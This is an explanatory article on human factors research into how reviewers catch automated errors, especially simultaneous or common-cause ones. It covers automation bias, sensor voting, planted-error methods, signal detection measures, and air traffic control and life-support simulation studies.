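# How human reviewers detect errors when several automated indications are wrong at the same time

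## What does it mean for several automated indications to be wrong at the same time?

Many jobs now consist of watching what an automated system reports and deciding whether to believe it. A control-room operator reads gauges, a pilot scans a warning panel, a radiologist looks at spots that software has marked on a mammogram, and an office worker checks documents that a language model has drafted. An *indication* is anything the system shows such a person as information or advice, such as a reading, an alert, a highlight, a diagnosis or a recommendation. If the system is meant to raise an alarm, its silence is also an indication, because people take it to mean that all is well.

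Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have measured for decades how often people notice wrong indications. Most of their experiments show a person one wrong indication and keep the rest of the display correct. Outside the laboratory, a dead power supply, a blocked pipe, a bad software update or an attacker can corrupt several indications together. The reading that a careful person would use to check a suspicious indication may then be wrong as well.

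In a hypothetical plant, three gauges in the control room (A, B and C) show the level of liquid in a tank, and an alarm should sound when the level passes 90%. One operator monitors all of this while doing other work.

### Wrong indications and wrong responses

An alarm can fail by staying silent while a tank overfills (a *miss*) or by sounding while the tank is half empty (a *false alarm*). Designers can usually trade one for the other by moving the alarm's threshold. The mine-detection experiment in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System* used two versions of an aid, both right on 83% of trials. One version gave a false alarm on 6 of 50 trials without a mine and missed 11 of 50 mines; the other gave 12 false alarms and missed 5 mines. An accuracy figure alone therefore doesn't show which kind of failure a person is more likely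 to encounter.

A *false-normal reading* is a wrong reading that looks normal, such as a gauge showing 60% on a tank that is 95% full. It is especially dangerous because it gives reviewers no reason to check it.

Researchers disagree about what should count as an "automation failure." Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that definitions are too narrow or too broad, leaving it unclear which failures fairly test a theory of human performance. They discuss three aviation events that do not fit the narrow definition. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, replies that keeping several definitions has benefits. For studying detection, it is enough to call an indication wrong when it differs from the real state of things, whether or not any component has broken.

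The person can err in two matching ways, both defined in *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA's Ames Research Center. An *omission error* happens when someone fails to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it, as when the operator lets the tank overflow because no alarm sounded. A *commission error* happens when someone follows the aid's directive without verifying it, or despite other indications that contradict it, as when the operator drains a half-empty tank because the alarm sounded. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, uses nearly the same pair for AI advice. Some researchers prefer to describe only the behaviour, not the psychology. They use the term *reliance*, which *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines as the tendency to accept the lack of an alarm as a true reflection of the world.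 Too much reliance in this sense produces omission errors.

Skitka's first experiment gives an idea of the size of the problem. Eighty students "flew" eight simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while also watching a map and a panel of gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid was imperfect and that the other instruments were always right. Over 100 events the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events; students who had never had an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. The wrong directives did more damage still: students followed 3.92 of the six on average, and only one student followed none. (The aid was still worth having. Students with it responded correctly to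 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 without it.)

Similar patterns appear in quite different kinds of work. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than when they had no software. In *The message matters*, participants searching for cancers missed more of them when the aid displayed "No Recall" than when it displayed "Recall". People can sometimes tell when an aid is wrong, though. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an aid's recommended manoeuvre on 75.3% of trials when it was right and on 56.6% when it was wrong.

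These related tasks don't provide direct evidence about simultaneous errors, because each concerns what people do with the output of one aid. In some of Skitka's events, three gauges went into the red together, but the gauges were right and only the aid was wrong, so a glance at the panel was enough to reveal the error.

### Automation bias and complacency

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow or wait for automated advice instead of checking for oneself. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its real error rate warrants. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, definitions of complacency vary but generally share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some normative rate, and performs worse as a result.

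The normative rate is awkward because someone has to decide what it is. If gauge A is wrong once in a hundred readings and checking it means a ten-minute walk to the tank, an operator who does not walk out every time is hardly complacent, and will still miss some errors. A missed error alone is therefore weak evidence of complacency. Skitka's students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. They estimated afterwards that it had announced about 81% of events, when it had announced 94%, so naive faith in the machine does not explain her results either.

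Researchers disagree about whether automation bias and complacency are distinct. Parasuraman and Manzey, in their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attribute both to shared mechanisms of attention and decision-making. Romeo and Conti report that other researchers stress that the two have different causes and arise in different situations, though they use the terms interchangeably themselves. The distinction still seems useful when several indications may be wrong, because an operator can check every gauge as often as she should, and so not be complacent, yet still see three wrong numbers.

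### Four ways in which simultaneous errors differ

*Simultaneous errors* are two or more indications that are wrong during the same period or in the same set under review. The term covers situations that have little in common from the operator's point of view.

Several indications can be wrong at the same time because of separate faults or a shared one. If gauge A has a loose wire and gauge B a worn float, the two errors are independent, and an operator who knows about one learns nothing about the other. If both gauges draw on one failing power supply, their errors have a *common cause*, meaning a single fault or attack that makes several indications wrong together. *On the definition of common-cause failures* points out that engineers have no standard definition of the term, but this meaning is enough for studying people.

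Simultaneous errors can agree or conflict. If three gauges all read 60% on a tank that is 95% full, the errors are *consistent*. A *cross-check*, which means comparing an indication with another source before accepting it, won't reveal the error if that source is another of the three gauges. If the gauges read 20%, 60% and 75%, the errors are *contradictory*, and the operator knows at once that at least two gauges are wrong, but not how full the tank is. Errors with a common cause often agree, but a power surge, for example, might throw each gauge off by a different amount. Independent faults can also produce matching errors by chance. This is most likely when an indication has only two states. An alarm is either on or off, so three alarms that are all wrong about the same tank must match.

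It also matters how many facts the indications concern. Three gauges on one tank concern one fact, the level in that tank. If three tanks have one gauge each and all three gauges are wrong, there are errors about three separate facts. Comparing those gauges is useless even when they disagree, because the tanks may well hold different amounts.

Finally, they differ in timing. According to Greg Stanley and Associates' *Single Fault Assumption vs. Multiple Faults in Practice*, a guide to industrial fault diagnosis, faults are unlikely to occur simultaneously, but earlier faults are likely to be still awaiting repair. If gauge A fails on Monday and nobody fixes it before gauge B fails on Thursday, the operator then has two wrong gauges at once. This is easier if the operator already knows about A and can discount it. It can also be harder, because one fault may hide the symptoms of the next,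 which engineers call *masking*. In the guide's example, a partly blocked fuel line keeps a car's engine from reaching high speed, so nobody can observe the faults that appear only at high speed.

### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose each of the three gauges is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong together is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

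or once in a million readings. If every error comes from a cause that the gauges share, all three are wrong together 1% of the time, which is ten thousand times as often. Nothing about any single gauge has changed between the two calculations.

Real equipment usually falls somewhere in between, which engineers describe with a *beta-factor*, the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. With an illustrative beta-factor of 10%, all three gauges are wrong together about 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of the time, or once in a thousand readings. Independent failures add less than one in a million, so the common cause accounts for almost all the simultaneous errors, even though it causes only a tenth of each gauge's failures. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) derives beta-factors from operating experience, as part of a project on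 accident risk in the petroleum industry.

Plants install several sensors so that they can tolerate the failure of one. In *two-out-of-three voting*, a common arrangement, the safety system shuts the process down when any two of three sensors call for it. Instrumentation Tools' *2oo3 Voting Architecture* describes the result as tolerance of one failure in either direction, meaning that one faulty sensor can neither cause an unnecessary shutdown nor prevent a necessary one. According to Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), engineers choose among such arrangements by weighing how the equipment fails, how much safety the plant needs and what an unnecessary shutdown costs.

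Let the tank stand at 95%, above the 90% limit. If gauge A sticks at 60% while B and C read 95%, two votes favour a shutdown and the system works. If A and B both stick at 60%, only C is right, its single vote is not enough, and the tank overflows. The voting logic counts votes and has no means of telling a correct majority from a wrong one. With independent errors this is rare. The chance that at least two of three gauges are wrong is

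3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

about 3 in 10,000, which is some thirty times better than a single gauge. With a fully shared cause it is 1%, and the two extra gauges have bought nothing.

Some plants increase the risk by using the same sensors for both control and safety. *What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors Using the Mid-Value for Control and 2oo3 Voting for Safety?* (2021) describes facilities that control a process with the middle value of three sensors and use a vote among the same three sensors to trigger the emergency shutdown. In the example, the middle value of 60, 60 and 95 is 60. The two readings of 60 cause the controller to keep filling the tank and also prevent the safety vote from stopping it.

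If two of a tank's three gauges give the same wrong reading, an operator who trusts the majority will think the third gauge, the only correct one, is broken. To notice the error, the operator needs information from somewhere other than the gauges. For example, the operator might remember that the inlet pump has run long enough to fill the tank.

### Noticing that something is wrong, and finding everything that is

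People can notice that something is wrong without knowing how much is wrong. McBride, Rogers and Fisk's systematic review of how people manage automation errors divides the process into detecting, understanding and correcting them. Several faults at once make some of these steps harder than others. According to Greg Stanley and Associates' guide, diagnostic software can still detect the abnormal symptoms in this situation, but isolating each fault becomes hard because the symptoms overlap and no single fault explains them all. Such software often chooses the smallest number of faults that fits the symptoms. An operator who does the same could find one bad gauge and stop looking for others.

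The difference is large enough to change what a detection rate means. In the earlier example of a plant with three tanks, each tank has one wrong gauge, and the operator has a 50% chance of catching any given error.

| How the catches relate | Catches at least one | Catches all three | Average number caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 87.5% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| All stand or fall together | 50% | 50% | 1.5 |
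| Always one or two, equally often | 100% | 0% | 1.5 |

The independent figures come from 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875 and 0.5³ = 0.125. An operator would catch either all the errors or none if, for instance, they either inspected all the tanks or never left the chair. The bottom row describes an operator who always catches at least one error but never all of them. All three operators have the same detection rate per error, 50%, so they cannot be distinguished by that rate alone.

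Which column matters depends on the kind of failure. If three gauges on one tank are wrong from a common cause, catching one error may be enough, since a sensible operator will then distrust the other two and send someone to look. If the gauges are on three different tanks, each error the operator misses may lead to an overflow. Readers therefore need to know whether a reported detection rate is the rate per error, the rate of noticing at least one error in a case, or the rate of finding them all, because one can be high while another is very low. They also need to know the scoring rule. Skitka counted any response to a silent event, correct or not, as a sign that the student had noticed it, so her omission figures measure noticing but don't show whether the student understood what had happened.

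## How do researchers measure whether people catch automated errors?

To measure what share of errors people catch, a researcher has to know the total number of errors, including those nobody noticed. Records of real work seldom include that number. Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cyber Vigilance* that a successful attack on a computer network may leave no trace, so nobody knows how many attacks its defenders have missed. Most researchers therefore create the errors themselves.

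### Planting errors

Experimenters plant *seeded errors* so that they know how many errors there are to find. They take outputs they believe to be correct, alter some of them, and give the whole set to reviewers. It counts as a *hit* when a reviewer reports an altered output, and as a false alarm by the reviewer, not the machine, when they report an unaltered one.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores, at most three per video, with scores at least two points away. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not mention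 the planted errors.

Good errors are surprisingly hard to plant. Dong and colleagues altered 34 scores and later threw out eight, because the experts' consensus was unclear or because nobody could have verified the error from the video alone. If they had kept those eight, nearly a quarter of the "errors" would have been unfair tests. The unaltered outputs needed checking too. Of 86 scores that the researchers left alone, six were already more than a point away from the reference answer, so they used only the other 80 as correct examples. (The reference answer came from a researcher who had also read the AI's commentary, so it isn't fully independent of the system under review.)

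Planted errors can also be too easy to find. Two 2026 papers illustrate this, though both test AI reviewers and not people. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, researchers planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the AI models found the first versions so easily that the test was useless. Some of the better errors came from deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, most systems caught more errors when the errors were more blatant. A detection rate from a study with planted errors therefore depends on those errors as much as on the reviewers, and it applies to real work only if real errors are about as hard to spot.

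### Many failures per person, or only one

Researchers must also decide how often the system should fail in front of each person. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) had twenty people supervise a simulated car that steered itself around bends. Each person completed 192 trials of 15 seconds, and the steering went wrong without warning in every trial, sometimes by a negligible amount and sometimes enough to put the car off the road in little more than two seconds.

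Because each driver experienced so many failures, the researchers could separate two sources of variation in takeover timing. About 61% of the variation came from the same driver responding differently from one trial to the next, and about 35% came from differences between drivers. With only one failure per driver, they could not have told whether a late response came from someone who usually monitors poorly or from someone who usually monitors well but was slow that time.

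People who see many failures come to expect them. Mole and colleagues varied the timing and severity of failures to make them less predictable, but still call their predictions a best case. They cite an estimate that drivers respond about one second slower when a takeover is unexpected. With that second added, their model predicts that more than 75% of failures on typical rural and motorway bends end with the car outside its lane.

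In a *single-failure design*, the system works properly for a long time and then fails once, and the researcher counts how many people notice. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, used this design in simulated air traffic control to study the effect of how reliable people expect a system to be, rather than how reliable they have found it. Repeated failures would have replaced that expectation with experience. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) used a single failure to study the effects of time on watch and task complexity. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) also studies air traffic control, but adds a second aid that may also fail.

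A single failure resembles a real surprise much more closely, but it yields only one yes or no per person. Suppose that the true detection rate is 50% and a group has 48 people. The 95% interval around the measured rate then extends

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 48) ≈ 0.14

in each direction, or 14 percentage points. If 24 of the 48 people notice the failure, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. The interval for the difference between two such groups is even wider, at about plus or minus 20 points, so an experiment of this size would usually fail to confirm a real difference of 15 points.

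Halving the interval takes four times as many people, or 192 per group. An experiment comparing one, two and three simultaneous errors at that precision would need 576 people, none of whom could take part twice. This may be partly why so few researchers vary the number of errors directly.

### Simulator runs

Trained crews are scarce, so researchers often stage a whole incident in a simulator and reconstruct what the crew understood. They can use computer logs of every reading and control action, video of what people said and did, and interviews about what they were thinking. In the hypothetical plant, a log might show that the operator closed the inlet valve at 14:02, but not whether she distrusted the gauges or was following a routine. The video might show her telling a colleague two minutes earlier that gauge A looked wrong. An interview can bring out doubts she never voiced, but by then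 she may know that the gauges were wrong and remember being more suspicious than she was.

A crew can also notice a failure but misunderstand it. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, describes a 1968 experiment in which Vreuls and colleagues made an autopilot fail while pilots were landing a simulated aircraft. Pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot went dead, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly steered off course. Some pilots who noticed a failure misidentified the axis that had failed, disengaged the wrong axis, or switched off the whole autopilot. A researcher could not tell from a log entry of "autopilot off" alone whether the pilot had understood the fault.

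Simulator runs help researchers follow a crew's reasoning, but they give poor estimates of how often crews catch automated errors, because the runs usually involve few crews, each scenario has its own peculiarities, and participants expect something to go wrong.

### Separating sensitivity from caution

A reviewer who reports every indication as wrong will catch every error. Researchers therefore need both the hit rate (the share of wrong indications that the reviewer reports as wrong) and the false-alarm rate (the share of correct indications that the reviewer reports as wrong). *Signal detection theory* uses the two rates to measure how well people distinguish wrong indications from correct ones, separately from how readily they report an error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI outputs.

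The theory assumes that each indication gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong indications produce more evidence on average, but the two kinds overlap. The reviewer reports an error whenever the evidence passes a personal threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d', is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas, in which H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate:

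d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive c means the reviewer is cautious about reporting errors. These formulas hold only if the evidence is normally distributed and equally variable for right and wrong indications.

Suppose that Ruth catches 80% of errors and wrongly reports 10% of correct indications, while Sam catches 60% and wrongly reports 2%.

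| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Sam | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.25 + 2.05 = 2.31 (unrounded) | 0.90 |

If two reviewers, Ruth and Sam, each check 1,000 indications, 100 of which are wrong, Ruth catches 80 errors and raises 90 false alarms, while Sam catches 60 and raises 18. Sam finds fewer errors because he demands much more evidence before reporting one, but he is slightly better at telling wrong indications from right ones. Ruth is the better choice for a plant where a missed error means an overflow. Managers there could also ask Sam to report errors on less evidence, which is a different remedy from training him to read gauges.

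The formulas break down when someone catches everything or raises no false alarms, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. Catching 5 out of 5 errors then becomes 5.5/6, or 0.92, and catching 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5/21, or 0.98. The person with more errors to find gets a higher d' for the same perfect score, so comparing d' between people who faced very different numbers of errors can mislead. In a single-failure design, each person's hit rate can only be 0 or 1, so an individual d' means very little.

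Researchers can avoid relying on one threshold by asking for graded judgements. Dong and colleagues used the experts' agreement ratings to calculate an *AUC*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen planted error gets a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct score, counting ties as half. The experts reached 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

### Why people miss rare errors more often

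Sawyer and colleagues tested how rarity affects detection in a task modelled on cyber-defence. For 40 minutes, 24 volunteers watched columns of internet addresses and port numbers and pressed a key whenever a new entry exactly matched one already on the screen. The display updated either 8 or 16 times a minute, and either 5% or 20% of updates contained a match. Each combination had six people, who caught the following shares of the matches:

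| | 5% of updates contain a match | 20% of updates contain a match |
|---|---|---|
| 8 updates a minute | 88.5% | 89.1% |
| 16 updates a minute | 55.7% | 77.2% |

People caught 72% of the matches when matches were rare and 83% when they were common. Almost all of that difference came from the fast display, but with six people in each combination of conditions, the evidence that rarity matters more at the fast rate fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Pace had a larger effect than rarity, as people caught 89% of matches at the slow rate and 66% at the fast rate. Detection also fell from about 80% to 69% in the last ten minutes.

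There are two main explanations for missing rare errors, and both may be true. Sawyer and colleagues favour limited attention, which constant judging uses up and which a fast display uses up sooner. The other explanation is a change of criterion. If almost every reading is correct, a slightly odd one is probably correct too, and a sensible person will want more evidence before reporting it. In signal detection theory, someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should set the criterion at

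c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d'

where p is the share of indications that are wrong. With Ruth's d' of 2.12, this gives c = 0.65 when 20% are wrong and c = 1.39 when 5% are wrong. Her hit rate would fall from 66% to 37% even though her ability to tell wrong from right had not changed at all. (That rule treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If misses cost more, the best criterion is lower.) The cyber-defence data can't settle which explanation is right, because false alarms were below 1% and the researchers did not analyse them.

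Rare errors are also hard to study in experiments. Sawyer and colleagues think that real attacks make up far less than 5% of what defenders see, but a lower rate would have given them too few matches to count. Planting errors makes them more common, which tends to make people better at finding them, so detection rates from seeded experiments are probably too high for systems that rarely fail. In one experiment cited in Gawron's review, people detected a smaller share of automation failures as the automation became more reliable.

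Errors that share a cause could make the problem worse. If errors always arrive in threes, the same total number of errors produces a third as many episodes, and the operator sees a longer run of normal readings before each one. This would probably lower detection, but the cyber-defence experiment doesn't test it, because it was designed so that matches never appeared in both halves of the display at the same time.

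### Response time, gaze and workload

Whether a response counts as catching an error often depends on the researcher's time limit. Sawyer and colleagues allowed three seconds, so a key press after four seconds counted as both a miss and a false alarm. In one of the flight-simulator experiments that Gawron reviews, pilots took between 12.7 and 263 seconds to respond to a slowly drifting attitude indicator, the instrument that shows how an aircraft is tilted. With a one-minute limit, some of those detections would have counted as misses.

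Leaving out people who never respond can make a worse alarm design look better. Suppose five operators use design X. Three respond after 10, 20 and 30 seconds, and two have not responded when the run ends at 60 seconds. With design Y, all five respond, after 10, 20, 30, 50 and 55 seconds. If the researcher drops the two who never responded, the average is 20 seconds for X and 33 for Y, so X looks better. The missing times are *censored*, which means the researcher knows only that they exceed 60 seconds. A fair comparison keeps all five people in both groups. The median is then 30 seconds for each design, but 60% have responded by the end with X and 100% with Y. Mole and colleagues observed a takeover in 85.6% of the trials they kept, and their model treated the rest as censored.

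A slow response isn't always dangerous. In Mole and colleagues' study, drivers responded about 0.64 seconds later for every extra second they had between a failure and the car crossing the lane edge, so their safety margin still grew by about 0.36 seconds. Some failures were so gradual that the car would not have left the road before the trial ended, so a driver who did nothing may have noticed the drift and judged that correcting it could wait.

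*Eye tracking* uses a camera to estimate where a person is looking. It can give strong evidence that an operator skipped a cross-check, for example by never turning towards gauge C, but it can't show that someone noticed an error. A person can look straight at a gauge without taking in the number, or read the number and believe it. This matters most for false-normal readings, because a careful look at a gauge showing 60% only confirms that it shows 60%. Researchers therefore need to pair gaze records with what people report or do. Eye measures can also indicate fatigue. Sawyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which blinking and pupil size changed as detection declined over a long watch.

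The *NASA-TLX* is a questionnaire on how demanding a task felt. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, and the ratings combine into a score from 0 to 100. In the cyber-defence experiment, the fast display scored 59.6 and the slow one 47.6. People caught fewer matches when matches were rare, but the workload score did not reliably change, so it can't replace a detection rate. People also complete the questionnaire after the task, so it can't show whether the task became difficult at the first error or the third.

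### Scoring several errors at once

When several errors occur at once, researchers first have to decide what counts as a detection. Suppose three tanks each have one wrong gauge, and the operator says, "I don't trust these gauges." If researchers score the case as a whole, she succeeds, because she noticed that something is wrong. If they score each error separately, she gets zero out of three under a strict rule, because she named no particular gauge, and three out of three under a generous one. If a fourth gauge is working properly, researchers using the generous rule should also count a false alarm. The pilots who switched off the whole autopilot are hard to score for the same reason. If the operator says that the power supply is failing, she has arguably found all the errors it caused without naming any of them.

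It is safer to record separately whether people noticed anything wrong, which errors they identified, and what they did about each one. Dong and colleagues did part of this by measuring the experts' stated agreement with the AI separately from whether the experts moved their own scores towards the planted error.

Several errors in one case also provide less information than the same number spread over separate cases, because a reviewer who is alert during a case is likely to catch more of its errors. Statisticians estimate the loss with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors per case and ρ is the correlation between catching one error in a case and catching another. Forty cases with three errors each contain 120 errors. These are equivalent to 120 independent observations if catches are independent (ρ = 0), 60 if ρ = 0.5, and 40 if the reviewer always catches all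 three or none (ρ = 1). At a detection rate of 50%, the 95% interval is about plus or minus 9 points when ρ = 0 and plus or minus 15 when ρ = 1.

Researchers can account for errors that share a case by resampling whole cases. Dong and colleagues repeatedly drew videos at random from their 12, keeping all the errors in a video together, and recalculated the result 5,000 times to see how much it varied. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* resamples whole papers in the same way. Dong and colleagues' interval doesn't show how much the result might change with different experts, because the same 12 experts judged everything. Their study also provides evidence from a related task. Some of its videos could contain up to three planted errors, but its research questions don't include whether three are harder to catch than one.

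The hardest comparison is between how often reviewers catch an error after finding another and how often they catch the same error when it is alone. Suppose that reviewers catch an easy error 90% of the time and a hard one 50% of the time when each is alone, for an average of 70%. When both are present, reviewers will usually find the easy one first, so the hard one will usually be second. Even if finding the first error has no effect on finding the second, they will catch the second about 50% of the time. A researcher who compares this with the 70% average will wrongly conclude that finding the first error reduced detection by 20 points.

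To avoid this, researchers can make three versions of the same material: one with both errors, one with only the easy error and one with only the hard error. They then compare how often people catch the hard error after finding the easy one with how often they catch it when it appears alone. In laboratory search tasks, people still miss second targets more often under this comparison, but the difference is smaller.

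A simpler check is to multiply the rates at which reviewers catch each error separately. If they catch one 90% of the time and the other 50% of the time, and the two catches are independent, they should find both 45% of the time (0.9 × 0.5). A much lower rate suggests that the errors interfere with each other. It doesn't show that finding the first caused reviewers to miss the second, since the pair might be harder to examine together.

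Even in the three-version design, reviewers who find the first error may be more careful than those who don't, and therefore more likely to find the second. If the researcher compares them with everyone who saw the hard error alone, their extra care could hide a real drop in detection. The researcher can instead compare each reviewer with themselves by having the same people review all three versions, spaced far enough apart that they don't remember the material.

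## Do people miss more when the indication they would check against is also wrong?

People probably do miss more, but only one experiment tests this at all directly. In a University of Western Australia study published in *Human Factors* in November 2025, 192 people worked as air traffic controllers in a simulation. The automation failed once for each person, and the researchers varied whether a second aid, which could have revealed the failure, was right or wrong at that moment.

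### One failure, with and without a working cross-check

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, describe a very similar task from the same university. Participants watch a map of the airspace, usually with about eight aircraft on it, and look for *conflicts*, which are pairs of aircraft that will come within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. To find one, they pick out two aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and judge how close they will get. Some such pairs are near-misses, which come close but keep the minimum distance.

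Two aids can help. A *highlighter* colours the pairs that need a closer look, including near-misses, and leaves the participant to judge them and act. A *resolver* automatically resolves a conflict by sending one of the two aircraft to a new altitude. The resolver has the higher *degree of automation*, meaning it does more of the person's work.

The 2025 experiment gave each of its four groups a different combination of aids and failures. The third column of the table compares each group's miss rate, the share of its members who missed the failure, with that of the group that had only the resolver. The last column shows the possible range of each group's miss rate, calculated from these comparisons. Since no miss rate can be below 0% or above 100%, the resolver-only group's rate must be between 8% and 58%, which also limits the other groups' rates.

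| Aids provided | What failed | Miss rate compared with resolver only | Possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolver only | Resolver | (baseline) | 8–58% |
| Both | Resolver | 8 points lower | 0–50% |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher | 23–73% |
| Highlighter only | Highlighter | 42 points higher | 50–100% |

When the resolver failed, people with a working highlighter were less likely to miss the conflict, and they noticed it 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had only the resolver. At 510 knots, a typical speed in this kind of simulation, an aircraft covers about 3.3 nautical miles in that time, or two-thirds of the minimum distance. If the highlighter failed as well, the benefit turned into a cost. The gap between having a right and a wrong second aid is

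0.08 + 0.15 = 0.23,

or 23 percentage points.

With 48 people in each group, the 95% interval around that gap would be plus or minus 12 to 19 points, depending on the absolute miss rates. So the gap is probably real, but it could be as small as 4 points. The 8-point and 15-point differences are less certain, since their intervals could be as wide as plus or minus 20 points. The interval around the 42-point difference would exclude zero whatever the absolute rates were.

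This is direct evidence about losing a cross-check, but not about finding several separate errors, because each participant faced only one conflict that the automation missed. When both aids failed, they made the same error about the same pair of aircraft by giving no sign of a problem. Participants could still check the map, which in this kind of simulation shows each aircraft's altitude and path, so a careful person can find the conflict unaided. A bad radar feed that put the aircraft in the wrong places would have corrupted the map along with both aids, and would presumably have caused more misses.

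### Why the group with only a highlighter did worst

People with two failed aids missed the conflict 27 percentage points less often than people whose only aid was a failed highlighter. The number of wrong indications is therefore a poor predictor of how many people will miss an error.

The researchers think that participants relied too much on the highlighting to show them where to look. Someone with only a highlighter has to resolve every conflict by hand, and can easily fall into moving from one highlighted pair to the next, missing conflicts that aren't highlighted. People who also had a resolver had fewer conflicts to deal with. They may have had more time to look over the rest of the map, but the experiment doesn't show whether they used the time that way.

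This result runs against the usual pattern. Griffiths and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found that a higher degree of automation improves routine work but leaves people less able to cope when the automation fails. Their own experiment is consistent with that finding. They gave 102 students a highlighter and another 102 a resolver, and each aid failed on six of 30 conflicts. When the aid missed a conflict, the highlighter group resolved it faster than the resolver group.

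The two experiments can be reconciled. Repeated failures may have taught the highlighter group to check uncoloured aircraft too. The experiments also measured different things, and a group can respond quickly on average even if more of its members never respond at all.

Other research on visual cues supports the explanation about attention. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, had 56 people search a room of 48 objects for one they had just been shown. In most searches, an augmented-reality headset gave them a cue, either an arrow pointing at the object, a small map marking its position, or a picture of it. For one group, the cue indicated the wrong object on 17% of trials. The arrow and the map helped more than the picture when they were right, but people were more likely to follow the most effective cue blindly when it was wrong.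 Warden and colleagues also cite earlier military research in which headset cues made people worse at noticing dangerous targets that had no cue.

Saving time is an understandable reason not to search everywhere just in case. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, one type of perfect cue cut the average search from 10 seconds to 5, and anyone who went on to inspect the rest of the room would lose that saving. These cue studies are indirect evidence, because they used a related task in which only one indication was wrong at a time.

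### When the correct data are a click away

People also accept wrong advice when every indication they could check it against is right. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied this with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits until a part breaks and an alarm comes on. The participant must then identify which of nine faults has occurred and order the right repair, while also doing two smaller tasks.

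An automated aid proposes a diagnosis, which the participant can check by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs. Each click shows a reading for ten seconds. Two to four readings are enough to confirm or refute most diagnoses, but for the hardest faults the participant must also try a control action and watch what happens.

The first experiment had 56 engineering students, who trained in one long session and returned another day for five 40-minute blocks. Fourteen worked without an aid, and the other 42 used one of three versions of it. The first version gave a diagnosis, the second also listed recommended actions, and the third carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. The researchers told these 42 students that the aid was imperfect and that they should check its diagnoses. During the experiment, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses before a wrong one.

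Eighteen of the 42 students who had the aid (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 other students, who had no aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. The number who accepted the wrong diagnosis did not differ reliably between the three versions of the aid (6, 7 and 5 of 14 students).

According to the computer logs, only 7 of the 18 students skipped a necessary check. The other 11 opened every reading they needed, and those readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis. Students who rejected the diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right, while those who accepted it did not slow down.

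Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out what such people had taken in. This time 88 students used the most automated version of the aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis at the end, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had checked and what they showed. Eleven students had accepted the error, by three different routes:

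| Route to the error | Students |
|---|---|
| Incomplete checking: did not open all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Looking without noticing: opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed | 4 |
| Discounting: correctly reported the contradictory readings but accepted the diagnosis anyway | 1 |

The student who discounted the readings could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings.

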